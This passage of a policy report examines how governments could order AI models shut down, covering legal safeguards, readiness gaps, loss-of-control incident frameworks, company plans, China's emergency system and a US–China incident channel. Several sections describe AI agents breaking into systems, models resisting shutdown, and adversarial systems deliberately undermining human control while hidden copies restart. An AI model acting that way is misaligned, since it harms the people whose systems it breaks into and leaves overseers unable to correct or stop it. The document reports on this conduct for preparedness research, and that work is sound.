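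**Published reasons** would take officials a few hours to write, or longer if they had to remove details useful to attackers. A law could require a short public statement on the day of the order, with the model's name, the type of danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Officials could give technical evidence to the court in private. Publishing the reasons might save time later, because the developer would know what to repair. For example, OpenAI had a list of demands to work from after Italy's regulator published them in 2023.

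**Court review** after an order is issued does not itself delay the first response, but it does little good unless it happens soon. After Michigan's legislature refused to extend the emergency, Governor Whitmer issued 123 more orders before the state's highest court ruled against her. A fixed deadline for the first hearing would also encourage officials to gather evidence before they act, which could delay action in an urgent case.

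**Compensation** for mistaken orders would make officials consider the cost of an order, which falls mostly on companies and their customers. Without it, officials who fear blame for an attack may act too quickly. In the earlier example, they would owe $980 million for false alarms if they shut down every flagged model for 20 days, but $147 million if each order lasted three days. Compensation would therefore encourage short orders, though a department with a small budget might hesitate even when it should act. Developers would have less reason to resist an order or hide a problem. To avoid rewarding carelessness, a law could limit compensation to models that the later check clears and deny it to developers that withheld evidence.

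## Are governments prepared to carry out an emergency order?

Governments can stop a model quickly if a cooperative developer runs it on its own servers. In June 2026, users lost access to Fable 5 less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic. Governments seem much less prepared for a model that resists shutdown, runs in several countries or exists as files on private computers. Research on these cases consists mostly of frameworks and one small pilot study.

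### What an order needs besides a legal power

An official's order has to reach an engineer who can stop the model, and the people who rely on the model have to cope without it.

| What must exist | What can go wrong without it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A named official on call, with a deputy | A warning waits for someone with authority | OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unseen for almost 36 hours |
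| Staff who can judge technical evidence | Officials restrict too much or too little | Officials and Anthropic worked through the evidence on Fable 5 mostly after the order |
| A secure line to each developer | The order arrives late, or an impostor sends a false one | Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the hours before the order |
| A tested way to stop the model | The developer stops too much, or misses some copies | Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans, so it cut off both |
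| A plan for services that depend on the model | Hospitals and others lose it without a replacement | Anthropic's older models stayed online |

The secure line has to verify who is calling as well as keep the call private, because otherwise an attacker could take a model offline by forging an order.

To stop a model, the developer has to close its website, block new requests, end the tasks that agents have already started, cancel any passwords those agents hold, and shut down copies on other companies' servers. It must also check its internal systems, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. It should keep the weights and activity logs for investigators.

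A hospital's plan would start with a list of the systems that use the affected model, including suppliers' products built on it. Staff would then need a replacement for each system, such as an older model or a paper procedure, and some practice using it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues warn in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that a simultaneous failure at the main AI providers could bring down services from banking to healthcare. An order against a widely used model could cause some of the same disruption.

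### Copies that no order can reach

A model's weights are computer files. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download them and run the model on their own or rented machines without contacting the developer. A copy works just like the original, and its owner can change it, for instance by removing the safeguards. An emergency order can make the developer close its download page, but it can't delete copies from computers that the developer doesn't control and often can't identify.

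Suppose 10,000 people have copies of a model and officials somehow persuade 99% of them to delete theirs. Any of the other 100 people can still share it again.

Officials could make the copies harder to use by ordering websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model. This would hinder people who need to rent many chips, but it would do little about a small model that runs on a few machines, or about copies in countries that ignore the order.

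Theft creates the same problem for weights that a developer meant to keep private. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. They wanted security protections in place before developers built sufficiently capable models, because protections added later can't recover stolen or leaked files.

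### Which abilities can't governments improvise?

Governments usually prepare for the emergencies they consider most likely and most harmful. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead, or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues think this excludes the kind of AI emergency that is hardest to predict. Their alternative, capability-based planning, has four steps:

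1. **Choose varied scenarios.** The researchers took four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Three yes-or-no questions divide each kind into eight cases. For loss of control, one question is whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves.
2. **List what a government might have to do.** Each ability pairs an action with a target, such as cutting off a model's deployment.
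3. **Rate each ability in each scenario.** Raters ask whether the ability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.
4. **Apply a strategy.** A cautious government might count only abilities with few side effects, while another might care only about the worst scenarios.

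Four threats with eight cases each would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives 28 in its text and 29 in one of its figures. The researchers chose varied scenarios because a narrow set distorts the results. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities.

In the pilot, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could supply without preparation was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do some of the work.

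Loss of control was also the threat that left the least room for failure. In the most demanding scenario, 12 of the 13 abilities the team rated had no substitute, so a government could have most of what it needs and still fail. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, and they failed independently, all 12 would work at once only 28% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be 89%.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the highest-ranked abilities under most strategies. But when the researchers counted only abilities that could alter the course of the crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a model's deployment qualified in 32%.

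The exact figures deserve little weight because the pilot was small and the team did the rating itself. No state has done some of these things, so the team could only make an informed guess about whether officials could improvise them. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, and real governments may have less capacity. The difference in preparedness between cyberattacks and loss of control is more believable than the percentages, because many countries have a cyber agency and few have anyone whose job is to recapture a model.

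Britain has a process that could supply the missing evidence. In 2026 its National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 kinds of emergency response and, for the first time, included a team that tried to find weaknesses. However, the British government classes AI as a chronic rather than acute risk. Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require from every department.

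### When the developer has lost control

A shutdown order works only if the developer can still stop its model. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what officials could do if nobody controls it. He distinguishes cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Response plans are useful only in the first kind. To prevent the second, he recommends strengthening infrastructure beforehand.

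He then divides the costly cases by cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to what people do. In an accidental one, people lose control without any AI system intending it, for example because many AI agents interact faster than people can follow.

| Severity | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve |
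| 1 | Shutting down networks and denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes "circuit-breakers", which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Adversarial incidents need a planned series of stronger steps that officials authorise deliberately.

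The framework also distinguishes containing a system from removing the threat. To contain it, officials would attack the data centres, networks, power, production and robots it depends on. If they restored these too soon, hidden copies could start up again. Officials would therefore need a way to confirm that the threat was gone before they lifted an order, which is far harder than checking that Anthropic had repaired a classifier.

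Gruetzemacher does not explain how officials would detect such an incident or confirm that it was real. This is a large omission, because a false alarm at the highest level could itself be a catastrophe. Shutting down the power supply would threaten many people, including those on life support. His advice to prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power is easier to accept, because they would also help in a storm or a war. He argues that officials would be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they knew that the public could survive it.

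### Companies plan separately

Leading developers publish safety policies that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) objects that these policies focus on preventing harm and contain little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would work together if prevention failed. In a crisis, these groups might be discussing their plans with each other for the first time.

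He says the gap exists because a company that slows its work or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while the benefits go to everyone, including its competitors. Companies also prefer vague plans because these leave them more room to bargain. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, people stopped contributing to a shared defence when they didn't know how much it would take to avoid disaster, even though they preferred to cooperate. Companies have also weakened their own promises. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on what the company's rivals verifiably do.

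Mengesha proposes a public register of emergency plans. A government body would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they would use. The body would then look for gaps and conflicts, such as two hospital suppliers that each name the other's model as their backup, or five developers that all rely on the same small team of outside experts.

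Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. The risk of losing the bond would give them a reason to write conditions that almost never apply, so the body would have to judge the plans as well as collect them. A company with a well-written plan may still be unable to carry it out.

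### What has changed since 2024?

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues used three hypothetical emergencies to examine the US government's readiness: a model escapes control, foreign actors steal a model's weights, and users bypass a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the first, worried employees don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The researchers recommended a hotline staffed by AI security experts, inspectors based inside companies, a dedicated emergency unit, written plans and regular drills.

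That problem has become smaller since California's SB 53 began protecting some employees who report dangers. Developers must also now report certain incidents in California and the EU. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, which resembles the proposal for inspectors.

What happens after a report arrives has changed much less. Mengesha and colleagues argue that reporting laws are written as if the recipient can find the cause, contain the model and repair the damage, but don't specify who that recipient is. The 2024 study also recommended dividing responsibility more clearly among agencies. Congress hasn't settled this either, since the two House bills would give the shutdown power to different departments.

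### China's emergency system

China has used its established emergency system for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials have begun to apply these phases to AI.

| Phase | Steps on AI by March 2026 |
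|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Public chatbots that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register before release |
| Monitoring and early warning | A February 2025 national plan lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases; later guidelines recommend automatic monitoring of what goes into and comes out of models |
| Response and rescue | Guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity |
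| Recovery and reconstruction | The same guidelines ask providers to review how they responded |

In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. An October 2025 update to China's Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

Most of this is still planning. The September 2025 guidelines describe how companies should prepare, but they aren't evidence that officials can stop a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues write that China's existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security faults, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well. They say China could also adopt measures such as suspending a dangerous model and running regular simulations. They cite a survey in which only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results, so officials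 may lack the evidence they would need.

OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download, was a small test of the system in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning about the agent in February. By 11 March, Reuters was reporting that regulators had moved to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies. The delay was therefore between 11 and 38 days, depending on the date of the warning. That is faster than most Western responses to warnings in 2026, but the regulators were dealing with organisations that the state already controls. The case is weak evidence of whether they could stop a private developer, and they couldn't recall the copies that other people had downloaded.

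### How long would an order take?

A timed drill would be the best evidence, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Mengesha and colleagues report a time measured in a government exercise on an AI emergency. Governments may have held such exercises without publishing the results. Chatham House, the London policy institute behind the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, runs scenario exercises for decision-makers. These can show that two agencies each expect the other to act, but they don't test whether an engineer can stop a model.

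In one real case, Anthropic took roughly 4 hours and 40 minutes to carry out the order against Fable 5. The company had hours of warning before the letter arrived, controlled access to the model and chose to obey.

That time is short compared with the weeks discovery and notification can take, but it would be a real weakness if an agent were already doing damage.

### Orders that have to cross borders

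A government can order a data centre on its own territory to stop running a model, but it needs help if the model also runs abroad. Gruetzemacher expects that in a worldwide loss of control, countries would have to either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty.

Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding international rules on advanced AI close to impossible at present. The United States doesn't want to restrain its own industry through treaties, and China can't accept outside inspection of confidential model weights. They think a crisis might change this, and that governments should have agreements drafted by then. Such a draft would settle the main duties and definitions, come in separate parts that suit different emergencies, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement. There is a precedent for drafting early. A US-led draft of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of certain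 gases in refrigerators and air conditioners, was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it.

The paper also proposes emergency powers in national law that start automatically when a defined condition is met, subject to court limits and public scrutiny. Automatic activation seems safer for an emergency call between governments than for a shutdown, because nobody can yet reliably measure most of AI's dangerous abilities.

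Another proposal is for allied countries to form rapid-response teams through their AI safety institutes, much as health agencies send experts to an outbreak. The teams could diagnose an incident quickly and help governments agree on its cause. They couldn't give orders to foreign data centres, so each country would still need legal power over its own. An alliance would also probably leave out China, which produces some of the most capable downloadable models.

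### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, from 25 and 26 September. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American text to "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

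A hotline between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by a runaway AI agent wasn't a deliberate attack. But the hotline's usefulness depends on details such as what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end, which the investor Stephen Wu was still asking about before the two presidents met in November.

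The United States and China were apparently still setting up the channel that month. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported on 11 November, 47 days after the American announcement, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing it. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, mentions AI safety risks but not the channel.

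Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By late November there was no public report of either government using the incident channel, though they might keep its use secret.

Even when a channel works, a government can use it to share only what it already knows. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system, and the company took as long to find and report the break-in as OpenAI did in Australia, the US government would have nothing to pass on for almost three months.
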